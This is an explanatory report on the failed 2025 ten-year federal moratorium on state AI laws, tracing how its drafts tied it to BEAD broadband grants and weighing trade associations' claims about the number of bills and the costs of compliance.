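# The 2025 trade association letters backing a federal moratorium on state AI laws

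## The proposed moratorium and the budget bill that carried it

In June 2025 several American trade associations (groups that companies fund to represent them, including by lobbying) asked the US Senate to keep a ten-year moratorium on state artificial intelligence laws in that summer's budget bill. One of them, the Consumer Technology Association, urged senators to "preserve the 10-year moratorium", and Republicans reprinted those words in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

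The proposed moratorium would have halted enforcement of state and local laws that regulate AI. Its wording changed several times in the six weeks between the House and Senate votes, affecting which states it would bind and what they stood to lose. Associations that wrote in early June were therefore defending a different version of the provision from those that wrote at the end of the month.

### The House text

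The moratorium began in the House of Representatives as section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, CIO Dive reported. The text that the U.S. Congress published would have barred states and their counties and cities from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. This is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The section would not have repealed the state laws or put federal AI rules in their place.

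The moratorium's scope depended largely on its definitions. An AI model was a software component that used computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. The broadest definition was that of an automated decision system, which covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so even plain statistics could qualify. The later Senate drafts kept this definition, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

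Some opponents thought the ban also covered data centres. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, argues in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* that the words "hardware" and "utility" include them. The section never mentions data centres, and a building that houses AI is not obviously a system that operates by using AI. The exemption for laws that streamline permitting and zoning supports the group's reading better, since those procedures mostly concern physical construction.

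The exemptions themselves were awkwardly drafted. A state could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. Beyond that, the bill spared laws that

- cleared the way for AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles to its use;
- put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and so on), unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems; and
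- charged only reasonable, cost-based fees, on the same terms as for comparable systems.

The bill joined its three tests with "and," so, read literally, it required a law to pass all three to be exempt. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would fail the first, because its main purpose is not to help AI spread. A court might have avoided that result by holding that such a statute does not "regulate" AI. The last Senate version, in the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, had an "or" between the first two tests.

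Laws written specifically for AI were much more clearly at risk. Utah requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI. California's AB 3030, which the Office of Representative Matsui (2025) cited in a letter of protest to Senate leaders, requires transparency when medical providers use AI to communicate with patients. Wisconsin requires a disclosure on political advertisements that contain AI-generated content, an example Tuquero (2025) gave for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each of these laws imposes a duty on AI that does not apply to other technology. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* adds Colorado's law, a broader statute on AI regulation. By early June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 new AI measures that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures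 figures cited by Tuquero.

### Why the Senate could not take the House text as it stood

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. Republicans, who held 53 seats, were relying on it for all of H.R. 1. The Byrd Rule, which dates from the 1980s according to Higher Ed Dive, keeps provisions without a direct budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. A provision that affects the budget can still fail if that effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

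The House text looked weak on that test. Section 43201 included $500 million to modernise the Commerce Department's own computer systems with commercial AI, but the ban was not a condition of that spending. None of the money was to go to the states, yet the ban covered all of them.

A promise that a state makes in return for a grant is easier to defend under the Byrd Rule. Arnold and Bullock (2025) write in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of an outlay, and that a state's undertaking not to enforce its AI laws could qualify as one. On 5 June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, published a draft that tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. A committee aide said the Byrd Rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*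 (2025). The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) judged that the House's blanket ban would probably have broken the rule.

### The condition on broadband money

The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet through projects in 56 states and territories. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. The argument that followed depended on the budget-law term "obligate." An agency obligates money when it legally commits it to a recipient, which can be long before the recipient may spend it, and "deobligates" money when it withdraws that commitment. By June 2025 NTIA had obligated the BEAD money to the states, but they still needed federal approval before they could use it to build networks.

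TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), a page by an advocacy group called the Transparency Coalition, gives the draft of 5 June in full. It worked as follows:

1. Congress would add $500 million to BEAD and let the program pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband.
2. NTIA could obligate no BEAD money to a state that was out of compliance with the moratorium (subsection (p)).
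3. The moratorium itself followed in subsection (q), in nearly the same words as the House ban. The exemption for criminal penalties had gone.
4. States would have to certify that they were complying, and NTIA could deobligate the grants of any that were not.

If the draft was meant to turn the ban into a condition of funding, it had an obvious flaw. Subsection (q) forbade every "eligible entity" to enforce its AI laws, and a state is eligible for BEAD whether or not it accepts more funding. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* argued on 13 June that this was still a standalone ban with a funding penalty added, which seems right given the wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the draft would also have let the department claw back existing grants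 from states that regulated AI companies.

Cruz's staff then rewrote the provision, and the committee published the new text on 25 June. The moratorium was now termed a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. It applied only to states to which NTIA obligated BEAD money on or after enactment. The new text also reserved $25 million of the $500 million for NTIA to negotiate bulk-purchase terms for AI infrastructure, and participating states had to use those terms or match them on cost. People familiar with the matter told Axios (2025) that the reserved sum had helped the provision pass review under the Byrd Rule. Democratic staff gave a related reason, that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had now estimated a small budgetary effect for parts of the section.

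### Was the whole fund exposed?

Cruz answered that no state had to take part. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate", since a state would have to pause enforcement "if - and only if" it chose a share of the new $500 million. His office told reporters that NTIA had already obligated all the older BEAD funds and that the CBO had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). The committee also maintained that participating states could still enforce technology-neutral laws, such as a ban on deceptive practices, which apply whether or not AI is used.

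The amounts involved explain why few opponents stopped there. Excluding the $25 million for purchasing terms, the new money came to $475 million, an average of about $8.5 million for each of the 56 states and territories. Utah's BEAD allocation was $317 million. A state that valued its AI laws could turn down $8.5 million fairly easily, but it could hardly give up its broadband funding.

Cantwell used Utah to show how the older money might come under the condition. Subsection (p) applied to amounts available under "this section", which she read as the section of federal law governing all of BEAD. It also covered money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee". NTIA had obligated Utah's $317 million to the state, but Utah had not yet obligated any of it to the internet providers that would lay the cable, so that later step could trigger the condition. Utah would have to certify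 compliance even if it wanted none of the new money. If it refused, NTIA could withdraw the $317 million and offer it again with the moratorium attached. The Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), and added that NTIA could hold up a state's final spending plan until the state gave in.

Two lawyers, Bullock and Arnold (2025), offered a narrower reading in *The AI Moratorium*. They agreed with Cruz that subsection (p) applied only to new obligations, but read the power to deobligate as covering "grant funds" of any date. A state that took even a small share of the $500 million could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant if officials later found it in breach, even if the breach was accidental. A state that took nothing was safer, but if NTIA withdrew its old grant for some other reason,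 such as poor performance, the replacement money would carry the condition.

Their account of the text is more careful. Cantwell's reading holds only if NTIA and the courts treat a state's own contracts with providers as new obligations under the statute, which is possible but a stretch. But an ambiguous text was enough for the threat to work, because the department that would interpret it also controlled the money. On the day the committee released the new version, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the "chaos of 50 different state laws". The $500 million program was optional, so it could do that only if every state joined.

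### The parliamentarian's rulings

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first cleared the provision on Saturday 21 June. According to Axios, she reviewed the "temporary pause" wording, which the committee published four days later. The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* reported that she met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of 25 June and raised concerns that the provision might break the reconciliation rules. Senators said the next day that she had reopened her review and wanted a rewrite. A source told Axios, for *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), that the problem was whether the condition attached to $500 million or to $42 billion, which was already in dispute. Cruz's spokesperson would not discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of wishful thinking.

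The Senate parliamentarian ruled again on Friday 27 June. According to the Senate Democrats' summary in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she found that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cruz declared the issue "settled", but Democrats could also claim a gain because the ruling kept the conditions off the older money.

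The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the Senate bill Republicans had posted by Saturday 28 June dealt with nearly every problem the group had raised. But Neenan (2025), in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, explained that the department could still deobligate a state's existing grant if the state accepted new funds and then broke the moratorium. Cruz's office did not deny this, but said that only states that had volunteered would run the risk. That describes the text fairly, but a state that volunteered would have risked its whole broadband grant for a much smaller one.

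Arnold and Bullock thought two Byrd Rule problems remained as late as 30 June. One was this exposure of older grants. The other was that subsection (q) read as a flat prohibition, so an AI company could probably invoke it in court to defeat a state's lawsuit. They argued that a defence for companies that are not party to the grant cannot be a term of the grant. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on that question, and the vote of 1 July made it moot.

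The table shows the texts up to 28 June, the day before a deal between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn cut the moratorium's term to five years. Associations that wrote between 5 and 24 June did so when only the first Senate draft was public, although the parliamentarian had by then cleared its replacement.

| Public from | Text | States bound, for ten years | New money | Existing BEAD grants at risk |
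|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | House bill, section 43201(c) | All | $500 million for the Commerce Department's own systems | None |
| 5 June | First Senate Commerce draft | On its wording, all states eligible for BEAD | $500 million added to BEAD | Those of any state that enforced its AI laws |
| 25 June | "Temporary pause" | States with BEAD money obligated after enactment | $500 million, including $25 million for purchasing terms | In dispute: from those of participating states in breach up to the whole $42.45 billion |
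| 28 June | Revised Senate bill | States that accepted the new money | $500 million | Those of a state that accepted new money and then broke the condition |

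## The letters from the technology associations

Three Washington associations that represent technology companies separately backed the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the American consumer technology industry, which it values at $505 billion, and runs the CES trade show. Small businesses make up more than 80% of its membership. NetChoice represents online businesses, and its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and PayPal, according to a court declaration on its behalf (Cleland, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the news site CFO Dive. NetChoice and CCIA both represent Amazon, Google and Meta, so their endorsements were not fully independent of each other.

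### What each association sent

CCIA (2025) was the first to comment, publishing a two-sentence statement by its president, Matt Schruers, on 13 May 2025, nine days before the House passed its bill. Schruers welcomed a halt to "inconsistent AI regulatory processes" and said that a consistent approach would keep American developers competitive. Two weeks later, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued the case more fully in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He objected to "discriminatory" state rules, meaning rules that apply to AI but not to other tools, and wrote that the House provision would exempt rules that were nondiscriminatory and "narrowly tailored". The House text did exempt rules that treated AI and comparable systems alike, but narrow tailoring alone would not have exempted a rule that applied only to AI.

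The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 24 June in a letter signed by its chief executive, Gary Shapiro. He argued that more than 1,000 state and local AI bills threatened to overwhelm startups with compliance costs, that China was moving fast, and that Congress needed time to write a national framework. He wrote that Congress had overridden state rules for the internet in the 1990s and that the internet had flourished. He added that states could still protect consumers through technology-neutral laws.

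Shapiro defended a "moratorium on the enforcement" of state AI laws and never mentioned broadband, although the Senate draft that tied the moratorium to BEAD grants had been public for nearly three weeks. As worded, that draft still forbade every eligible state to enforce its AI laws, so his description fit that part, but it left out the financial penalty. Others were discussing the penalty openly. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter of 23 June, the agency and six state attorneys general objected both to outright preemption and to putting conditions on federal funds. Americans for Tax Reform, which also supported the moratorium, explained in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* that access to BEAD now depended on a state's compliance.

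The mismatch grew after CTA wrote its letter. On 27 June the Senate Commerce Committee reprinted Shapiro's request on a page that described the provision as an "optional" $500 million program. CTA had asked for a general halt to enforcement, but the committee used its words to promote a program that states could supposedly decline.

NetChoice also sent the Senate a letter supporting a "temporary pause" on state AI regulation. According to its undated summary, it argued that companies could not comply with 50 different regulatory frameworks and that a pause would give the federal government time to develop a national approach. After the parliamentarian found that the provision complied with Senate rules, the association issued a press statement, NetChoice's *Senate*. The statement dates the ruling to "this weekend", which fits the ruling of Saturday 21 June. Amy Bos, NetChoice's director of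 state and federal affairs, warned that conflicting state laws would crush small businesses and give China an edge, but did not mention that the pause would last ten years.

### The letter that all three signed

No 2025 letter jointly signed by CTA, NetChoice and CCIA has been found, though one may exist. Broader business coalitions sent joint letters that June, including one led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) on 9 June.

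All three associations signed a letter to Congress on 28 January 2026, almost seven months after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity organised the letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), and most of its 43 signatories were free-market policy and advocacy groups. They asked for much less than CTA, which had wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and had named the bill that would do it. The signatories asked Congress to preempt "certain" AI-specific laws temporarily, without naming the laws or the number of years, and did not link their request to broadband money. Groups could sign without agreeing on which laws to preempt or for how long, which may help explain why so many did.

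The coalition's reasoning had also shifted. It warned that a few states could end up setting national standards. This differs from a "patchwork", the associations' word for many differing state laws that apply to the same product. If every company builds its product to satisfy California, companies face one set of rules, but people in other states had no vote on them. That complaint is easier to defend than the claim that companies face 50 incompatible regimes.

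CTA and NetChoice, but not CCIA, signed another coalition letter on 24 March 2026, which Independent Women (2026) published. The signatories urged Congress to adopt President Trump's national AI framework and accepted that states had an important role in enforcing their laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

### The committee's list of supporters

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries. Seven are technology associations: CTA, NetChoice, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, ACT The App Association and the Technology Councils of North America. Google and Meta are listed individually, as are the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. Amazon, Apple and CCIA are not on the list. It also includes the Meat Institute, an association of petroleum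 producers, and two members of the administration promoting the measure, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House adviser David Sacks. One entry covers nearly 200 local and state chambers of commerce.

The committee drew up this list itself and gave no date or statement for any entry, so the list does not show that each organisation approved a particular text on a particular date, as a signed letter would. The supporters' positions differed in the sample of statements the committee published alongside it. The National Retail Federation wanted a halt to the enforcement of both existing and future state laws. In the passage the committee quoted, ITI supported the $500 million for AI infrastructure and a "predictable national framework" but did not mention a moratorium. The statement for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, came from a single scholar, Will Rinehart.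 The list is good evidence that these organisations had said something favourable, but weak evidence that they had all endorsed the same policy.

### More than 1,000 bills

CTA's letter is the most detailed of the three associations' appeals to the Senate, and its claim about the number of bills was correct. Wagener's article for CCIA, *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (November 2025), puts the number of AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year at 1,134, of which 131, or about 12%, had become law. NetChoice blurred the distinction between bills and laws in its June statement when it warned of "more than 1000 regulations", most of which were proposals that never took effect.

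Other researchers reached different totals. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, a rebuttal for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and found that 219 of 1,065 bills had been enacted. They noted that many AI bills only create task forces or allocate money. For a narrower measure, they used a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which covers bills that would regulate private companies in general rather than one sector. A Brookings Institution review, reported in PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025), also found far fewer than 1,000.

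| Count | Period or date | Bills | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, from a National Conference of State Legislatures list | List updated 10 July 2025 | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| Winters and Weiland, from the Vanderbilt database | Updated 11 August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Brookings, in PYMNTS | First six months of 2025 | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| IAPP tracker, in Winters and Weiland | Updated July 2025 | 56 | 6 | 11% |

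The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill, and the sources disagree even about individual states. Winters and Weiland named Georgia among the leading states for enacted AI laws, while Wagener's table shows none for Georgia. His figures also stop in July, so they omit laws that governors signed later in the year.

The tracker's six laws come closest to what CTA was worried about, but a low count does not refute its argument, because one strict law in a large state can affect companies everywhere. For example, Wagener said that if a state let individuals sue over an AI tool, insurers might refuse to cover the tool anywhere in the country. CTA needed to show that particular state laws were costly or incompatible, but Shapiro did not name any. He called many of the bills "outright contradictory" without giving an example of two that a company could not obey at once.

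The California agency and the attorneys general replied that state privacy laws, which nearly 20 states had adopted, were "remarkably consistent" because states copied and consulted one another. They had an interest in keeping their powers, and similar laws can still differ in costly details. But their example shows that many states can legislate on one technology without producing chaos. CTA's forecast has since looked somewhat better. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 after its governor rejected CCIA's request for a veto.

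### The internet precedent

Shapiro wrote that Congress had "preempted patchwork regulation of the internet" with laws like the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, and that America had gone on to lead the digital revolution.

The Act stopped states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online commerce more than once or more heavily than comparable offline sales. It did not restrict their privacy or consumer-protection laws, and states went on to pass new ones. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and every other state eventually followed. In 2018 California adopted a comprehensive privacy law and Vermont began to register data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. The American internet industry grew to dominate much of the world while states were regulating it, so its success is poor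 evidence that a new technology needs protection from state regulation.

The precedent has some force. The ban on discriminatory taxes rests on the same idea as the moratorium's exemption for laws that treat AI and other systems equally. CTA could also have cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Section 230 goes well beyond tax, but it replaced state rules with a federal rule, and the AI moratorium included none.

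The tax law also shows that temporary measures can last. Congress first passed the ban for three years, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016.

### Competition with China

CTA warned that China had "unified national investment and a centralized AI strategy", and that a regulatory patchwork would make America fall behind. NetChoice made the same argument more briefly. Neither offered evidence that state laws had slowed American AI companies. The Chinese advantages CTA named were money and central planning, and halting state enforcement would have provided neither. CTA's argument works only if state compliance costs are large enough to affect competition between countries, which its letter did not show.

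The California agency answered that strong state protections had not stopped California from becoming one of the world's largest economies. This is weak evidence at best, since California might have grown faster with fewer rules. The March 2026 letter that CTA and NetChoice signed does more to weaken the associations' case. Its signatories credited Trump's policies with nearly $3 trillion in AI investment and with keeping the country in the lead. The Senate had rejected the moratorium almost nine months earlier, so this had happened while states remained free to enforce their AI laws. The associations could reply that the worst state laws were still to come, but that is a weaker claim than the urgent one they made in June 2025.

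### Time for Congress to act

CTA's most reasonable argument was probably that a national framework takes time to write, and companies might spend heavily on complying with state rules that Congress later replaced. But the provision set no deadline for a federal law, and the argument does not explain why the pause should last ten years or why it should continue if Congress did nothing.

Opponents doubted that Congress would use the time to pass a federal law. In a letter to Schumer, Friends of the Earth pointed to technology bills that had died despite bipartisan support. The Open App Markets Act, which aimed to loosen large companies' control of app stores, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 20–2 in February 2022 but never became law. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, argued that a moratorium would make federal legislation less likely because companies would gain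 leverage to stop it. Companies that want uniform rules have to bargain for a federal law while states can regulate, but under a ten-year moratorium they could benefit from blocking one.

Later events fit this account but cannot prove it. NetChoice (2026) was still asking for a national framework in the summer of 2026, and Congress had not passed one by late November. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, at first barred states from adding certain obligations for developers of the most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reported that one of the bill's sponsors then moved to turn that clause into floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in force. If the moratorium had passed, supporters of state regulation would have had far less to bargain with.

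### Could technology-neutral laws do the job?

Shapiro wrote that states could still regulate "deceptive practices, discrimination, or safety risks" as long as they did not single out AI. Other supporters said much the same, though not always accurately. The House language would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws as well as new ones, but the advocacy group Alliance for the Future (2025) told the Senate on 28 May that it would prevent new AI laws from taking effect.

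Colorado's 2024 AI law is a fair test of the claim because it concerns discrimination. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. If a landlord's screening software turned away applicants because of their race, Colorado could still have enforced a general ban on housing discrimination under the moratorium, because such a ban applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Shapiro was right to that extent. But the AI law also places duties on the companies that build and use such software, including a duty to assess it for discrimination. A landlord who picks tenants by hand has no such duty, so the law treats AI differently from its alternatives, and Colorado could not have enforced it under the moratorium.

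Colorado would have lost a way to find discrimination. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition argued that without rules on AI transparency, states might be unable to enforce even their general laws. The House text made this a real danger because it would have barred states from imposing documentation requirements on AI alone. Colorado could have avoided the problem by requiring every landlord to document every decision, whether or not software was used. That rule would have been technology-neutral, but it would have created new paperwork for many of the small businesses that CTA said it wanted to protect.

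The moratorium's effect on privacy laws is harder to determine. The Senate Commerce Committee said that the moratorium would not affect a state's technology-neutral privacy laws. Yet 17 states, by the California agency's count, had privacy laws that let people opt out of automated processing used for decisions with legal effects, such as a refusal of credit. These laws cover all kinds of data handling, but the opt-out right applies only to automated processing. The agency believed that the moratorium threatened this right, which is plausible given the broad definition of an automated decision system.

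Connecticut is one of the 17 states. When its legislature considered the broad AI bill in March 2026, NetChoice (2026) testified that the bill was unnecessary because existing statutes dealt with the risks of AI. One of the two statutes it named was the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, which contains the opt-out that the moratorium might have made unenforceable.

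## The joint letters from chambers of commerce and small-business groups

In June 2025, business groups sent Congress two joint letters supporting the moratorium. CTA, NetChoice and CCIA signed neither. Most of the signatories represented businesses that would use AI rather than build it, and they mainly worried about the cost of complying with many state laws.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, led the first letter, sent to the Senate's two party leaders on 9 June. Five other national associations signed it: Career Education Colleges and Universities, the Independent Petroleum Association of America, the Meat Institute, the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors and the North American Association of Food Equipment Manufacturers. About 180 state and local groups also signed, nearly all of them chambers of commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee seems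 to have rounded this up to nearly 200 in its list of supporters. The groups came from 44 states, so 88 of the 100 senators had at least one signatory in their state. California had 33, more than any other state.

The Chamber and its co-signatories wrote that a moratorium would give Congress time to adopt targeted rules "as necessary". They did not promise a federal law in exchange, and their wording left open the possibility that Congress would adopt no rules.

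U.S. Black Chambers and six other small-business organisations sent the second letter on 27 June (U.S. Black Chambers, 2025). The other six were Women Impacting Public Policy, the National Asian/Pacific Islander American Chamber of Commerce and Entrepreneurship, the National Association of Women Business Owners, the National Small Business Association, the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council. They wrote that the moratorium would prevent "a premature rush to enact laws", but did not mention its effect on existing laws. Like the Chamber, they left out the condition on broadband money.

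The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025), which represents startup investors, wrote separately to Senator Thune on 26 June. It warned that contradictory state laws posed "existential risks" to early-stage companies and asked for both the ten-year moratorium and federal standards.

### Why small firms might pay more

Both joint letters argued that differing state laws burden small firms most. Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. A company has to find out what the law requires, change its software and write the notices, whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If that costs $27,000, a firm with $1 million in annual sales spends 2.7% of its revenue, while a firm with $100 million spends less than 0.03%. The larger firm probably also has its own lawyers.

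The seven groups added that AI could help small firms catch up with bigger rivals, for instance by automating their bookkeeping or answering customers' questions. A law that discouraged small firms from using AI could therefore widen the gap.

This is the letters' best argument, but it applies only to laws that bind small firms. The Chamber also argued that even a state without AI rules would feel the effects of other states' laws, because companies would build a single national product that complied with all of them. That may well happen, but it fits awkwardly with the first argument. If a software company builds its chatbot to satisfy the strictest state, a bakery that buys the chatbot has much less compliance work to do in each state. The bakery might pay a higher price or get fewer features, but that would result more from strict regulation than from differences among state laws.

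### The adoption figures

The Chamber wrote that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, citing the accounting firm PwC. It did not estimate how much of that sum American state laws put at risk.

Both letters include a figure of 91%, but the figures come from different surveys. The Chamber took its figure from Salesforce's *Nearly 80% of SMBs with AI say it will be a game changer*. Salesforce, which sells AI software, surveyed 3,350 leaders of small and medium businesses across four world regions in 2024. Of those with AI, 91% said it boosts their revenue. The Chamber changed this to "will boost", which made it a forecast.

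The seven groups used the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2024), for which Teneo Research surveyed 1,100 American firms with fewer than 250 employees. In that survey, 91% of firms using AI expected it to help them grow. This figure matches the earlier 91% by coincidence, and both cover only firms that had already chosen to use AI. Across the Chamber's whole sample, 60% thought AI would help their business.

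The letters also described the same 25% figure differently. The Chamber wrote that 25% of small business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns. The seven groups wrote that a quarter of small businesses gave such concerns as their reason for not adopting AI, which could mean a quarter of all small businesses or a quarter of those without AI. Teneo had asked only the firms without AI. Since 40% of the sample used generative AI, the share of all small firms not using AI for this reason was closer to 15%.

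Firms could also choose several reasons. The two most common, at 31% each, were not seeing how AI would help and not knowing enough about it. "Legal or compliance issues" could include copyright or federal law, which a moratorium on state laws would not have changed. Still, the share choosing that answer had risen from 20% in 2023, which gives some support to the Chamber's view that legal uncertainty was a growing obstacle.

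The Chamber told senators that a majority of small businesses worried about the cost of complying with other states' laws. The figure was 51%, a point lower than the year before, and the question covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI. Jordan Crenshaw wrote in a later article for the Chamber that 65% were concerned about conflicting state and local AI laws. The worry seems real, but neither survey measured what the laws would cost.

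### What fifty laws would cost

The seven groups gave a first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810 per business under a draft California rule on automated decision-making technology. The rule covered businesses that used the technology for important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, and for some kinds of profiling and training. It required businesses to notify people beforehand and let them opt out, and in many cases to explain on request how they had used the technology.

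The groups quoted the range from Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute. The range originated in Behnke, Chang and colleagues' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), which California had commissioned. These economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours, at $91.14 an hour. They set the hours by their own judgement, drawing on what industry experts had told them about related rules. No company had yet complied with the rule, so they had no actual spending to measure.

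Rinehart thinks the official estimate is too low, partly because many small firms would have to hire outsiders. At the market rate he found for front-end engineers, $395 an hour, the same work would cost $94,800 to $142,200. His objection is fair for firms with no developers of their own. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. The estimates from Claude and Grok fell between 450 and 730 hours, while ChatGPT's was 80 to 300. These are weak evidence because Rinehart had no real firm's costs to check them against. He called all the estimates "heroic".

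The seven groups went on to claim that separate state laws would amplify the cost "exponentially". Suppose that all fifty states passed such a law at the California price, and that work done for one state never helped with another. A firm that all fifty laws covered would pay:

- at the low end, 50 × $21,874 = $1,093,700;
- at the high end, 50 × $32,810 = $1,640,500.

This is linear growth, because each law adds the same amount to the cost. Under exponential growth, each new law would multiply the total. If each one doubled it, ten laws would cost 512 times as much as one. Contradictions between states could raise the cost above the simple sum. If every pair of laws needed separate work to reconcile, 50 laws would produce 1,225 pairs, and the cost would grow roughly with the square of the number of laws, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

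Adding up the full cost of complying with each law gives a total of more than $1 million, which would ruin many small firms. But when a firm can comply with several laws together, that total is an upper bound, and few small firms would come near it.

The California rule applies only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. A firm with less than about $28 million in annual revenue is exempt from that law unless it buys, sells or shares the personal information of more than 100,000 people a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A restaurant that uses a chatbot to take bookings would normally have no obligations under the rule. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimated that the agency's whole package of new rules would affect between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses. If other states copied the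 thresholds, a small firm would have to cross one in every state to be covered in all fifty.

Behnke and colleagues noted that companies subject to Colorado's AI law would already be doing some of what California required, and they expected California's rule to add less cost as other states passed similar laws. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* says businesses may reuse a risk assessment prepared for another state if they add whatever is missing. Shared work can quickly reduce the total cost. If each law after the first cost a fifth as much as the first, a figure chosen only for illustration, fifty laws would cost about $236,000 to $354,000.

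The seven groups acknowledged that they were quoting the cost of California's automated decision-making rule before the state made it "less burdensome". The privacy agency's May 2025 redraft cut projected first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, according to the National Law Review (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. These totals also include cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so they do not show the new cost of the decision-making rule alone. But the agency did narrow that rule by excluding technology whose use includes human involvement.

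The final package could still be expensive for the small firms it covers. The agency estimated that they would pay $6,058 to $38,225 initially, then $16,377 a year. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the decision-making requirements, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The seven groups' other example, the European Union's AI Act, weakens their argument against a patchwork of state laws. They wrote that studies had put the initial cost of compliance at hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the Act is a single law for 27 countries, so that figure is evidence about the cost of strict regulation. An equally strict federal law could cost American firms just as much.

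### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

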